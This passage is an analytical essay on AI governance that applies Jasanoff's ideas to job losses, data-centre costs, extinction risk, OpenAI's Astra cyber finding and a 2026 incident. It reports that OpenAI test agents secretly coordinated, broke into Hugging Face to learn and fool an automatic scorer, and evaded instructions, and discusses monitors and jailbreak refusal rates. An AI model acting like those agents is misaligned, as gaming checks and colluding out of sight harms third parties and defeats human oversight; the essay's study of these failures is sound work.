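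Jasanoff is right that analysts shouldn't stop at the group, but some harms are visible only in statistics. A 23-year-old who applies for forty jobs and hears nothing can't tell whether the cause was AI, a weak economy or a poor covering letter. Only the records of many people can show a pattern. Interviews can then show how a lost year affects someone with debts and no family nearby, which payroll records don't contain.

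Official attempts to assess how risks and benefits are distributed have mostly failed. European regulators judged new veterinary medicines on quality, safety and efficacy, and during the debate over biotechnology some people wanted to add a "fourth hurdle", the product's social and economic impact. Policymakers dropped the idea after what Jasanoff describes as a brief debate. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, arguably had a duty to study such impacts, but Congress dissolved it in 1995. Jasanoff adds that President Clinton's 1994 instruction to federal agencies on environmental justice had produced few dramatic results.

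She says little about why these attempts failed. One problem with the fourth hurdle was that a regulator could have used it to keep out a safe product merely because it threatened existing producers. That is a much stronger argument against letting such an assessment block a product than against publishing the assessment.

### How the adding-up decides

Assessors have to combine many people's losses into an overall judgment. Suppose each of 10,000 people loses 10 units under policy A, and each of 1,000,000 people loses 0.1 units under policy B. The total loss is 100,000 units in both cases, but policy A concentrates it on far fewer people.

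| Rule | Policy A | Policy B | Worse policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the losses | 100,000 | 100,000 | Neither |
| Square each loss, then add | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | A |
| Count the people who lose anything | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | B |

Everyone using this table agrees on the data. They reach three verdicts because they add up in three ways, all of which belong to one family. If assessors raise each loss to the power *k* before adding, then

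$$\frac{\text{total for A}}{\text{total for B}} = 100^{\,k-1}$$

Adding up the losses corresponds to *k* = 1, adding up their squares to *k* = 2, and counting the people who lose to *k* = 0. One decent reason to choose a *k* above 1 is that a small loss may come out of someone's luxuries and a large one out of their rent. But that doesn't settle whether *k* should be 1.5, which makes A 10 times as bad as B, or 2, which makes it 100 times as bad.

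Vulnerability changes the size of each person's loss, so it is counted before the losses are added. If half the people under policy B are so poor that the same bill does them five times the damage, they lose 0.5 units each and B's total loss rises to 300,000. B is then worse than A by simple addition, but A is still worse if each loss is squared before adding (1,000,000 against 130,000).

### Young workers in exposed jobs

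The evidence on AI and jobs looks more like policy A, with a large loss for a fairly small group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month through June 2026, using records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure, an estimate of how far a language model could automate an occupation's tasks.

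Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11% from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10%. Had the exposed jobs kept pace, employment in them would stand at 1.10 times its starting level instead of 0.89, so the shortfall is

$$\frac{1.10-0.89}{1.10}\approx 19\%$$

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and the youngest workers' losses barely affect that figure because they make up less than a tenth of the sample. Firms mostly hired fewer young workers rather than dismissing more. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to do tasks outright, while employment was flat or rising where people used it mainly as an aid.

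Jasanoff raised this question about AI in *Is AI friend or foe*, a Harvard Gazette podcast discussion. The computer scientist Martin Wattenberg mentioned a study in which ChatGPT helped less-skilled people most, which might reduce inequality. Jasanoff asked what would happen if this meant ChatGPT could replace less-skilled jobs but not higher-skilled ones, and recalled that machine looms had displaced lower-skilled workers. The payroll records give her worry some support, although the differences they show are by age and experience rather than skill.

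Economists disagree about whether AI caused the gap. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) blame much of the fall in junior hiring on remote work, which makes beginners harder to supervise and teach. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home (rank correlation 0.77). When they estimated the effects of AI exposure and remote work separately, each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they estimated them together, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

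The timing also raises doubts about whether AI caused the relative decline in junior hiring. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Its title gives the author's view that remote work broke office jobs into separate tasks that AI could then take over. If so, it may be a mistake to treat remote work and AI as competing explanations.

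Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the rival explanation, remote work, using Lambert and Schindler's own measure of it. In firms they could follow since 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen 17.9 points behind the least exposed fifth. Controlling for remote work reduced the gap only to 15.2 points, while controlling for education reduced it to 9.1. With controls for remote work, education and interest rates, the gap was 8.0 points with a standard error of 5.7, too imprecise to rule out zero. Controlling for education may remove a separate cause of the gap, or it may remove part of AI's own effect, if AI replaces what people learn from textbooks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal.

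Other evidence is mixed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. This is compatible with the payroll records, since young people who don't get a job exposed to AI may take another, perhaps worse, job. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) describes research by the economist Joshua Mask, who found lower earnings among new workers in jobs exposed to remote work but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI.

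The ifo Institute counted 14% fewer full-time workers aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations in Germany than in 2022, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on young people across the 27 member states. Their hiring rate fell from 17.9% in 2022 to 15.9% in 2025, but the rate for people aged 30 to 49 fell by a similar proportion, from 10.2% to 8.9%.

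The gap in the American payroll records is therefore fairly well established, but its cause is still unclear. This uncertainty matters less for vulnerability, because a graduate without savings needs help whether AI or remote work kept them from being hired. It matters a great deal for distribution, because the Swiss citizens' assembly wanted a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and nobody could set that levy fairly on the present evidence.

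### Paying for the data centres

For most households, the cost of data centres is closer to policy B, a small loss spread over many people. Cornell University researchers studied four large American power grids and about 4,000 existing and proposed data centres. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* reports that data centres were responsible for $8.25 billion of grid costs in 2025. According to Kantra, in *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs*, they paid only 38% of this and other customers paid the rest.

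This can happen without anyone intending it. Grid operators often divide the cost of new lines according to past consumption, which doesn't include data centres that haven't been built yet. The rules also spread costs across state borders, so people in New Jersey and Pennsylvania helped pay for upgrades tied to data centres in Virginia. West Virginia and Ohio had some of the largest cost increases and some of the lowest reported use of generative AI, so many of the people paying there don't use the product.

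The two reports describe the study's figure for rural households differently. CBS News says that energy costs rose 76% more for some rural and lower-income residents than for urban residents. Kantra says that the share of households spending more than 6% of their income on energy grew 76% more in the countryside than in cities. Kantra's version would partly measure vulnerability, because an identical price rise pushes a poor household over the 6% line and leaves a rich one well below it.

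Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania found a much smaller effect on household prices. They examined 385 data centres and 42 utilities and attributed about 4% of the rise in household prices to new data centres, according to Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*. A household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $1.70 more. The researchers' paper is preliminary, and it doesn't directly contradict the Cornell study, which traced who paid for infrastructure, not how the average price changed.

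A data centre can lower other people's bills, because it is one more customer to share the fixed costs. Roberts (2026), in *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*, discusses estimates from the Brattle Group, a consultancy, that a large new user can cut other customers' rates by as much as 6% or raise them by as much as 9%. Most of the difference depends on things regulators control, such as minimum bills. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a literature review, also lists storm recovery, fuel costs and work to strengthen the grid as reasons for rising prices.

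People who live next to a data centre are closer to policy A. In *How data centres disrupt the lives of local communities*, Gour, Maibach and Ortiz (2026) list effects on air, water, noise, land and energy costs, and report that poorer families suffer most. Fortune (2026) reported a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans said they would oppose an AI data centre near their home. Averaging these neighbours' losses with everybody else's $1.70 would hide how large those losses are.

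### What a rights assessment covers

Under Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act, public bodies and private firms that provide public services will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI system. So will firms that use AI to score people's credit or price life and health insurance. They must describe how, how long and how often they will use the system, which categories of people it is likely to affect, and what specific harms those people could suffer. They must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

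A city that uses AI to assess benefit claims would therefore have to consider, for example, claimants whose disabilities make their records look unusual. This is a real improvement on a single accuracy figure. But the article requires the city to identify categories of people, and Jasanoff thinks analysts who stop there stop too soon. It doesn't require anyone to consult the people in those categories, and the Act's preamble only suggests involving them where appropriate.

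The assessment covers distribution much less well than vulnerability. The city doesn't have to say who profits from the system, what else the money could have bought, or who had the power to refuse it. An ordinary private employer that screens job applicants with AI has other duties under the Act but doesn't have to carry out this assessment. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties concerning systemic risk, so Article 27 doesn't require them to assess a model's effect on junior hiring or electricity bills. Each assessment also covers only one use of one system, so thousands of them could be completed without any recording a fall in hiring across the whole economy.

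### If everyone would die

Human extinction seems to make these distinctions pointless, because everyone would be equally vulnerable and nobody would keep the profits. It would rank as the worst outcome under all three rules in the table, since every person would suffer the greatest possible loss. On this view, the size of the harm overrides its distribution, and an argument about who pays for a substation looks trivial by comparison. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a war killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99% of people, because it would also prevent all the history that survivors could have had.

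But developers don't choose extinction. At most they choose to run a risk of it, and when they choose, people's prospects are very unequal. Suppose a project kills everyone with probability *p* and otherwise succeeds. A person who would gain *G* from success, and who values staying alive at *V*, does well to accept the gamble only if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pV*, that is, if

$$p < \frac{G}{G+V}$$

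Suppose *V* is 1,000 for everyone (all the numbers here are invented). An investor who would gain 250 should accept any risk below 20%, while a bystander who would gain 1 should refuse any risk above about 0.1%. At a risk of 1%, the investor would accept the project and the bystander would refuse it, although both face the same death, so the project proceeds if only investors have a vote.

Someone who cares only about the total can reply that it already rules out this project, and with these numbers that is correct, because the expected losses of eight billion bystanders far exceed the gains of a few investors. The two views lead to different conclusions when the gains are larger and more widely shared. If AI brought medical advances worth 20 units to every bystander, each of them would come out ahead at a 1% risk, and the total would favour continuing. Someone who cares about distribution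 could still object that a few people had taken the risk for everyone without asking. Averages would also be misleading here, because someone dying of cancer has little life left to lose and perhaps a cure to gain, while a healthy child has much more to lose and less to gain.

Extinction would be so harmful that preventing it seems to deserve a great deal of effort, but the size of the harm doesn't determine who may risk it. A company would need some authority to impose a risk of death on everyone even if its calculations were perfect. It needs that authority even more when it did the calculations itself and expects to collect much of the gain.

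Jasanoff hasn't made this argument. In the Harvard Gazette podcast, she complained that people who talk about AI and extinction say very little about how it would happen, while the promised benefits are specific. She wondered whether they imagine AI systems taking over nuclear arsenals or displacing the human capacity to think. Her complaint is weaker now that METR and others have described possible early steps, such as a rogue deployment inside a company, though these fall well short of a complete route to extinction.

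The route to an AI catastrophe matters because many routes would kill some people before others, and might stop before killing everyone. In 2003 Jasanoff discussed the sociologist Ulrich Beck's point that modern risks often cut across class, so wealth doesn't guarantee protection. She added that in many other settings poorer people are still more vulnerable. An engineered epidemic could threaten everyone but first reach the people who can't afford to stay at home.

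### A distributional section in a system card

When a developer releases a model, it could report who is exposed to the model's risks and who benefits. The table applies Jasanoff's questions about vulnerability and distribution to a system card, which she has not done herself.

| Question | What the developer would report | Data it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Whose work changes? | Use by occupation, separating tasks the model does outright from tasks it assists with; hiring by age and experience | Its own usage records; payroll records from outside |
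| Who pays for the electricity? | Where the data centres are, how much power they draw, and what share of new grid costs their operators pay | Metered consumption; contracts with utilities; household bills by income and place |
| Who would suffer most from misuse? | Likely targets and how quickly each could recover | Incident reports; repair times; interviews with people at the likely targets |
| Who gains? | Income from the model; who can afford it, and in which countries and languages it works well | Sales and usage by region; surveys that include people who don't use it |
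| Who decided? | Who approved the release, who could have stopped it, and which objections they rejected | Minutes and other records of the decision |

Some of the data already exist. Anthropic publishes an index of the tasks people use Claude for, which separates automation from assistance, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues relied on it. The electricity row would be harder to fill in. Brookings' *Confronting and addressing rising energy bills linked to data centers* explains that contracts between utilities and data-centre operators are confidential, so it is hard to identify the public's share of the cost. A developer could publish its own contract terms, or let a regulator check them in private and publish the public's share.

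No card could include a count of the jobs lost to one model, because several companies' models reach the same workplaces, new versions appear within weeks, and economists can't yet separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. The employment figures would make more sense in an annual report on the whole company, with each card recording what the new model changes. The rows on misuse and on the decision belong in the card, since both can differ from one release to the next.

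The developer would also have to report more than averages. For electricity, it could report the average increase in household bills, the increase for the worst-affected tenth of households, and the number of households whose bills rise above 6% of their income as a result. If it combines losses into a single score, it should show the result under at least two rules. Somebody outside the company should pick those rules before the data arrive, because a developer that picks them afterwards can choose a value of *k* that suits it.

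## Admitting ignorance and learning from failure

A developer could fill in every row of a distributional section and still miss a harm that no row covers. Jasanoff wants institutions to admit such gaps, and in a way developers already do, since their system cards describe the limits of their tests. But the company would usually release the same model to the same people on the same day without those caveats. To take ignorance seriously, a company has to act differently because of it, and a small calculation helps to show how.

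### A range instead of a number

Suppose that releasing a model brings a gain of 10 units and that a disaster would cost 1,000 (all the numbers are invented). If the disaster has probability *p*, the expected result of releasing is

$$10 - 1{,}000p$$

The company's experts agree only that *p* lies between 0.001 and 0.1. The expected result is +9 at the low end and −90 at the high end, and it changes sign at *p* = 0.01.

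A single estimate hides this. An assessor who has to report one number might take the midpoint, 0.0505, and get −40.5. Another, who thinks in factors of ten, might take the geometric mean, 0.01, which makes the release neither good nor bad. A third, slightly more optimistic, might choose 0.005 and get +5. All three know the same things about the model. An executive who sees only one of these results will probably take it for a fact about the model, when it mostly reflects how the assessor picked one number from the range.

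Now suppose the company can wait, at a cost of 3 units, for tests that would reveal *p*. It would then release the model only if *p* was below 0.01.

| | If *p* is 0.001 | If *p* is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | +9 | −90 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the tests, then decide | +6 | −3 |

Waiting is never the best choice in hindsight, but it is at most 3 units worse than the best. Never releasing could be 9 units worse, and releasing now could be 90 units worse.

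Somebody who prefers to compare averages has to judge how likely each column is. Let *q* be the probability that *p* is 0.001 rather than 0.1. Releasing now is worth 99*q* − 90 on average and waiting is worth 9*q* − 3, so waiting is the best of the three options when *q* is between about 0.33 and 0.97. An expert who puts *q* at 0.4 and one who puts it at 0.95 disagree strongly about how dangerous the model is, but both should vote to wait. The company can therefore act without settling on a single number in that range.

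The example optimistically assumes that tests reveal *p*. If each trial either ends in disaster or doesn't, testers who want 95% confidence that *p* is below 0.01 need 299 trials in a row without a disaster. They can't release a model 299 times, so they use simulated attacks and similar substitutes, and then have to argue that these are close enough to real conditions.

### A harm that nobody has listed

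If nobody has thought of a harm, there is no *p* for the tests to reveal, and the 3 units provide only time for somebody to think of it. The company could add an "other" line with a probability of 0.005, but that number would be a guess.

It can still limit the damage. Suppose an unknown harm does *d* units of damage per user per day, reaches *n* users, and goes on for *t* days before somebody stops it. The loss is

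$$d \times n \times t$$

No one knows *d*, but the company chooses *n* and has much influence over *t*. If it releases a model to a million people and takes 30 days to notice and stop a problem, the harm runs for 30 million user-days. If it starts with 10,000 people and stops the problem in 3 days, the total is 30,000 user-days, so the loss is a thousand times smaller whatever *d* is.

Most of the tools for dealing with ignorance lower some part of this product. A staged release lowers *n*. Monitoring shortens the time it takes to notice a problem, provided the monitors look for odd behaviour in general and not just the items on the list. A stopping rule, which sets in advance who halts the system and on what sign, shortens the time between noticing and acting, because staff don't have to win an argument first. All three depend on the release being reversible, as it is when a model runs on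 the company's own servers but not when anyone can download its files.

The product also shows where these tools are weak. Some harms don't grow with the number of users, because one user with a stolen password may be enough to cause them. Others occur before there are any users, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when the tests caused harm.

### The "cannot rule out" decision

OpenAI has acted on an admission of this kind. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" a Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that view only the night before. Under its safety framework, a model is at the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given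 only a general goal. OpenAI had placed earlier models no higher than the level below, "High".

Many organisations treat ignorance as permission to carry on. OpenAI instead paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of it as an agent, including in training. It also promised tests by government agencies and outside safety organisations. The framework requires the company to slow development until it has the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

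OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. The "cannot rule out" finding doesn't fully explain these delays, since OpenAI was also responding to the July attack.

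OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that on 1 September, after more tests, the company confirmed the model was at the Critical level. If it had waited for that proof, it would have spent 25 days developing a Critical model under controls meant for a weaker one. One success doesn't vindicate the rule, because if Astra had been below the threshold, the rule would have wasted weeks of work. But that is the kind of loss in the bottom row of the table, and it is much smaller than the −90 the rule is meant to avoid.

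In Stirling's scheme, OpenAI acted on uncertainty rather than ignorance, because the danger had a name and a written definition, but the company didn't know whether this model was capable of it. The rule couldn't work for ignorance. No developer can rule out a harm that nobody has described, so a rule that covered such harms would forbid every release. Somebody therefore has to list the dangers to rule out. Here OpenAI wrote the list and also decided how much evidence would have been enough to rule this one out. Some of the measures it took would still help with unlisted harms, especially the monitoring of everything Astra does as an agent.

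The confirmation did not stop the release. OpenAI judged that its safeguards were sufficient, so the uncertainty moved from what Astra can do to how well the safeguards hold. In tests where people tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement. It still means that someone who tried ten times, with the same odds each time and no other barrier in the way, would succeed at least once with probability

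$$1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 0.59$$

Other barriers, including programs that screen requests and closer checks on suspicious accounts, may make the true figure far lower. OpenAI also kept *n* small where it was least sure, by releasing the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first.

### Does a warning need a route?

OpenAI could write its rule because it could describe the danger. Warnings of human extinction are often much vaguer about how it would happen, which was Jasanoff's complaint in the 2024 Harvard Gazette podcast. Yet in 2003 she wanted technologies of humility "to make apparent the possibility of unforeseen consequences". A disaster is no longer unforeseen if someone can describe every step leading to it, so her demand for those steps may conflict with her own idea.

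There are good reasons to demand that a warning specify the pathway to harm. Without one, nobody can test or refute the warning, or block the danger at a particular point. People can also use a vague threat to justify almost anything, including more power for the companies that issue the warning. Jasanoff was mainly objecting that the warnings were vague while the promises were detailed, and she thinks that in America talk of promise tends to drown out talk of fear. On that view, specifying the pathway would help the people who are worried.

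Martin Wattenberg, the computer scientist in the same discussion, made the best argument on the other side. People worried about early steam engines because some blew up. The industrial revolution also brought terrible working conditions and, much later, nuclear weapons and damage to the ozone layer, which he thought would have been very hard to anticipate. Anyone in 1800 who demanded a specific account of how the technology would cause harm would have heard mostly about exploding boilers. Wattenberg recommended observing closely and actively gathering information.

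Jasanoff welcomed this but asked who would be responsible for the observing. In her experience societies chronically fail to pay for monitoring, because "Brakes are not as exciting as accelerators." Her example was waste. People began managing it long after they began producing it, and only after some very large disasters, such as the contamination around nuclear weapons plants. Her point about funding seems the more important one, since watching for an unspecified danger requires observers, who need a budget.

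People who fear extinction from AI sometimes compare facing it to playing chess against a grandmaster. A beginner can expect to lose without being able to name the moves. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who demands the whole sequence of events, but it assumes that the opponent is far stronger and wants to win, and both points are disputed in the case of AI. Evidence on them, such as what models can do and whether they pursue aims their developers didn't intend, could partly substitute for a detailed account of how extinction would happen.

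How much detail a warning needs probably depends on what the speaker wants done about it, a distinction that neither Jasanoff nor Wattenberg draws. Permanently banning a technology is a drastic step, so people may reasonably ask for a detailed account of what the ban would prevent. Recording what agents do during tests is a much smaller step and helps against many different dangers, so a rough account should be enough. Before July 2026, the possibility that agents under test might get out and attack somebody would have been a good enough reason to monitor them, even though hardly anyone would have predicted that they would do it by starting a message board.

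### Caution has unknown costs too

The example of the delay assumed a cost of exactly 3 units, a figure a critic could fairly question. If the cost is instead *c*, and *q* is one half, waiting is worth 4.5 − *c* on average. If *c* could be anything from 0.3 to 30, that value ranges from +4.2 to −25.5, so waiting, like releasing, could turn out to be either beneficial or harmful. Humility therefore requires admitting ignorance about the cost of caution as well as about disasters.

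The July attack provides a real example. Staff at Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents broke into, tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. They had to submit large amounts of real attack material, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes this constraint as one the company "did not anticipate". Thomas Wolf, a co-founder, argued afterwards that defenders need wide access to nearly the best tools within hours or even minutes (WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026)). A developer listing the costs of those safeguards beforehand would probably have thought of annoyed customers, but perhaps not of a company in the middle of an attack.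 (Hugging Face added that it wasn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models.)

OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. It also warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including cyber defence.

The best reason for leaning towards caution is that a company can often release a model later, while nobody can undo a disaster. But some harms from waiting are also permanent. A patient may die before a treatment arrives, or a less careful rival may release a model first. Companies should therefore lean towards whichever choice can be reversed, which is usually but not always delay. A company could also treat a safeguard as it would a model, by introducing it in stages, counting the people it wrongly blocks, and setting a date on which it lapses unless renewed.

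### One attack, several explanations

These tools reduce the damage from a surprise, but preventing the next one requires learning from it. That is hard if, as Jasanoff argues, a failure has several plausible causes. She compared officials explaining a policy failure to historians arguing over why a regime fell. In 2003 she wrote, "Institutions see only what their discourses and practices permit them to see."

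The attack on Hugging Face is a good case to try this on because several parties have explained it in public. In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than it puts on its products. It intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages on a shared internal system, and about 700 of them joined the attack, which peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and told the public the next day.

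OpenAI published its full explanation on 26 August and summarised it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day, two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They analysed about 1,300 records of the agents’ actions and reasoning.

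| Account | Main causes | Changes | Outside its scope, or still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | Two weaknesses in how it processed data | Repaired the weaknesses, replaced credentials, made alerts faster | Who had attacked, and why |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Cheating, persistence and unauthorised cooperation by its models; safeguards that didn't cover internal tests; early warnings that it failed to act on | Stronger isolation and monitoring; training models to stop at broken tasks; clearer rules on who can halt a run | Parts of its own response, which it was still reviewing |
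| METR and Redwood, 26 August | Impossible tasks, large budgets, and a channel that let agents combine their efforts | None proposed, since remedies were out of scope | How the behaviour arose in training; how well the safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation worked |

In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had first understood the attack mainly as a security issue, and only later as the work of models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. This counts against the strict version of Jasanoff's sentence, since an institution came to see something that its first description had left out. The change is less surprising, though, because misalignment was already a standard category at OpenAI.

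The two August accounts differ in emphasis on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI named attempts to cheat by looking up solutions as a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers, and that they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The accounts overlap, because OpenAI also described agents worrying about the scorer, which didn't actually make the check that worried them. The difference still affects the remedy, because a company that blames the search for answers will hide the answers better, while one that blames the agents' efforts to satisfy a scorer will give them an acceptable way to report that a task can't be done. OpenAI's figures support the second remedy. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 (22% of the total) made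 up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

Other explanations focus on human decisions. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told the Associated Press that talk of an AI acting on its own draws some criticism away from the company, because switching off safeguards is a human decision. OpenAI's later experiments support this point. When OpenAI ran similar tests with the settings it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold. Cools also said that the system had followed specific instructions, but the evidence is against him. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents were instructed to use only one intended method and went to enormous effort to get around this restriction.

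A further explanation is that OpenAI missed or failed to act on warnings, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages on a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the message board. The company also had monitoring software but hadn't run it on these tests. It later estimated that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. Leaving the tests unmonitored is the sort of chosen ignorance that Pamuk worried humility would excuse.

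Most of these explanations are compatible, since the attack needed weak points at Hugging Face, tasks that couldn't be solved, a way for agents to cooperate, and nobody watching. But they imply that different people need to change, so it matters who chooses among them. Jasanoff's 2003 paper opened with the sociologist Charles Perrow, who forecast a series of "normal accidents", failures that happen when ordinary faults in complicated systems combine unexpectedly. On his view, the next accident will come from a different combination of faults, so fixing the ones behind this attack is only modestly reassuring.

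OpenAI's repairs can be judged against that. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation and placed tempting targets around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the behaviour it had seen, but weaker evidence about behaviour it hasn't seen. The company more or less conceded this when it wrote that future incidents may not resemble this one. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubted that better security controls alone would prevent similar incidents.

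A new stopping rule may help more than the repairs to particular faults. When OpenAI's monitors raise one of their most serious alerts, the staff on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Like the decision on Astra, this makes stopping the default when people are in doubt, and it lets them act on a new kind of failure before they understand it. The rule would have helped in July only if the monitors had been running.

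### Whose account is missing

Jasanoff also wanted societies to weigh explanations from people at the margins. The independent investigators were at least outsiders, but OpenAI set the period they could examine and agreed with them on seven questions to investigate. OpenAI had requested one of these, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The company could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed some context about how the main model was trained and used.

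The investigators had six days on the premises and couldn't question that model. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators wrote that they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They disclosed all of this themselves. They also thought OpenAI had set an excellent precedent by letting them in.

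According to The Decoder, METR had earlier called for outside investigators to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. Both questions were out of scope here. The work was oddly divided, with outsiders examining the agents and OpenAI examining itself with help from advisers it had hired.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed another gap. OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt its researchers had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues described the instructions only in general terms, so readers can't check for themselves whether different wording might have kept the agents within bounds.

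Hugging Face has published its own account, first in the July disclosure and then in a detailed technical report. OpenAI's summary mentions the other people affected only in describing how the agents advanced, by collecting users' exposed credentials and taking over an application that belonged to another cloud company's customer. It includes little more about the OpenAI team that noticed the problem in May, and omits what the team's members made of what they saw, whom they told, and what answer they got. They might trace the failure to a quite different origin than their managers do, but none of the seven questions gave the investigators a reason to ask them.

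## Civic epistemology and how nations test expert claims

Readers of the different explanations of the attack on Hugging Face had to decide which to believe. One might have wanted critics to question OpenAI's staff in public, as lawyers do in court. Another might have asked who led the investigation and whether that person had a good record. A third might have trusted only a committee that the company, its critics and the government had all agreed on. Jasanoff argues that such preferences belong to a country's political culture, so they differ between countries.

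Sheila Jasanoff introduced the term "civic epistemology" in *Designs on Nature* (2005), a book on the politics of biotechnology in the United States, Britain, Germany and the European Union. *Civic Epistemologies*, a page on her website, defines them as the "stylized, culturally specific ways" in which publics expect the state to produce, test and use knowledge when it makes decisions. "Stylized" suggests a recognisable form, such as that of a trial or a public inquiry. People may notice an expectation only when an official breaks it. The definition concerns what governments claim to know, and STEPS Centre's *Science, Knowledge, Power & Politics*, a report on a seminar she gave, lists among her open questions whether the idea also extends to social movements and corporations.

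A civic epistemology concerns how people expect the state to reach an answer, whereas public opinion is what they think the answer should be. Public opinion would not have predicted US policy on labeling genetically modified (GM) food, for example. In *Regulatory diversity*, a 2006 review of Jasanoff's book in Issues in Science and Technology, the science policy researcher Erik Millstone describes a government survey from the last months of the Clinton administration. It found that about 74% of Americans wanted labels on food with GM ingredients, but the administration opposed labels and never published the result. Europe had required them since 1997.

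Civic epistemology also differs from scientific literacy, which is how much science people know. In *Cosmopolitan Knowledge*, Jasanoff (2011) sees no glaring difference in public understanding of science between the United States and other Western countries, yet Americans argued much longer and more bitterly about climate change.

Trust in science is more closely related to civic epistemology, but Jasanoff treats trust mainly as a result of it. In *The Discontents of Truth & Trust in 21st Century America* (2022), she argues that institutions keep the public's trust only when they test claims in the way their public expects. Surveys could therefore find the same level of trust in two countries whose publics would lose it over quite different scandals.

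### Six ways to compare three countries

Jasanoff compares the United States, Britain and Germany on six dimensions. The table summarizes what she writes about them in several articles and does not quote her book.

| Dimension | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Style of public knowledge-making:** who produces the knowledge, and how | Interested parties produce rival claims and attack each other's | Respected people consult and reach agreement | Experts and political representatives work out a shared position |
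| **Accountability:** who can make decision-makers answer for themselves | Courts | Parliament and the administration | The legislature |
| **Demonstration:** what counts as a convincing proof | A claim that survives its opponents | Facts open to observation and common sense | A reasoned case that experts have built together |
| **Objectivity:** how to avoid bias | Remove every interest | Rely on experienced people of good character | Include every relevant viewpoint |
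| **Basis of expertise:** why anyone should listen to this person | Qualifications in a discipline | A record of public service | A place on a body that represents the relevant views |
| **Visibility of expert bodies:** how much outsiders see | A lot, since the contest is public | Less, since people rely on the members' reputations | Less, since experts can negotiate in private |

The last row is the least secure. Its German entry extends Jasanoff's remark that closed-door negotiation among experts is less popular in America than in many European countries. The British entry draws on geographer Gail Davies's *Locating the ‘culture wars’ in laboratory animal research* (2021), which found that British scientific advice in that field depends more on trust and professional experience than on openness.

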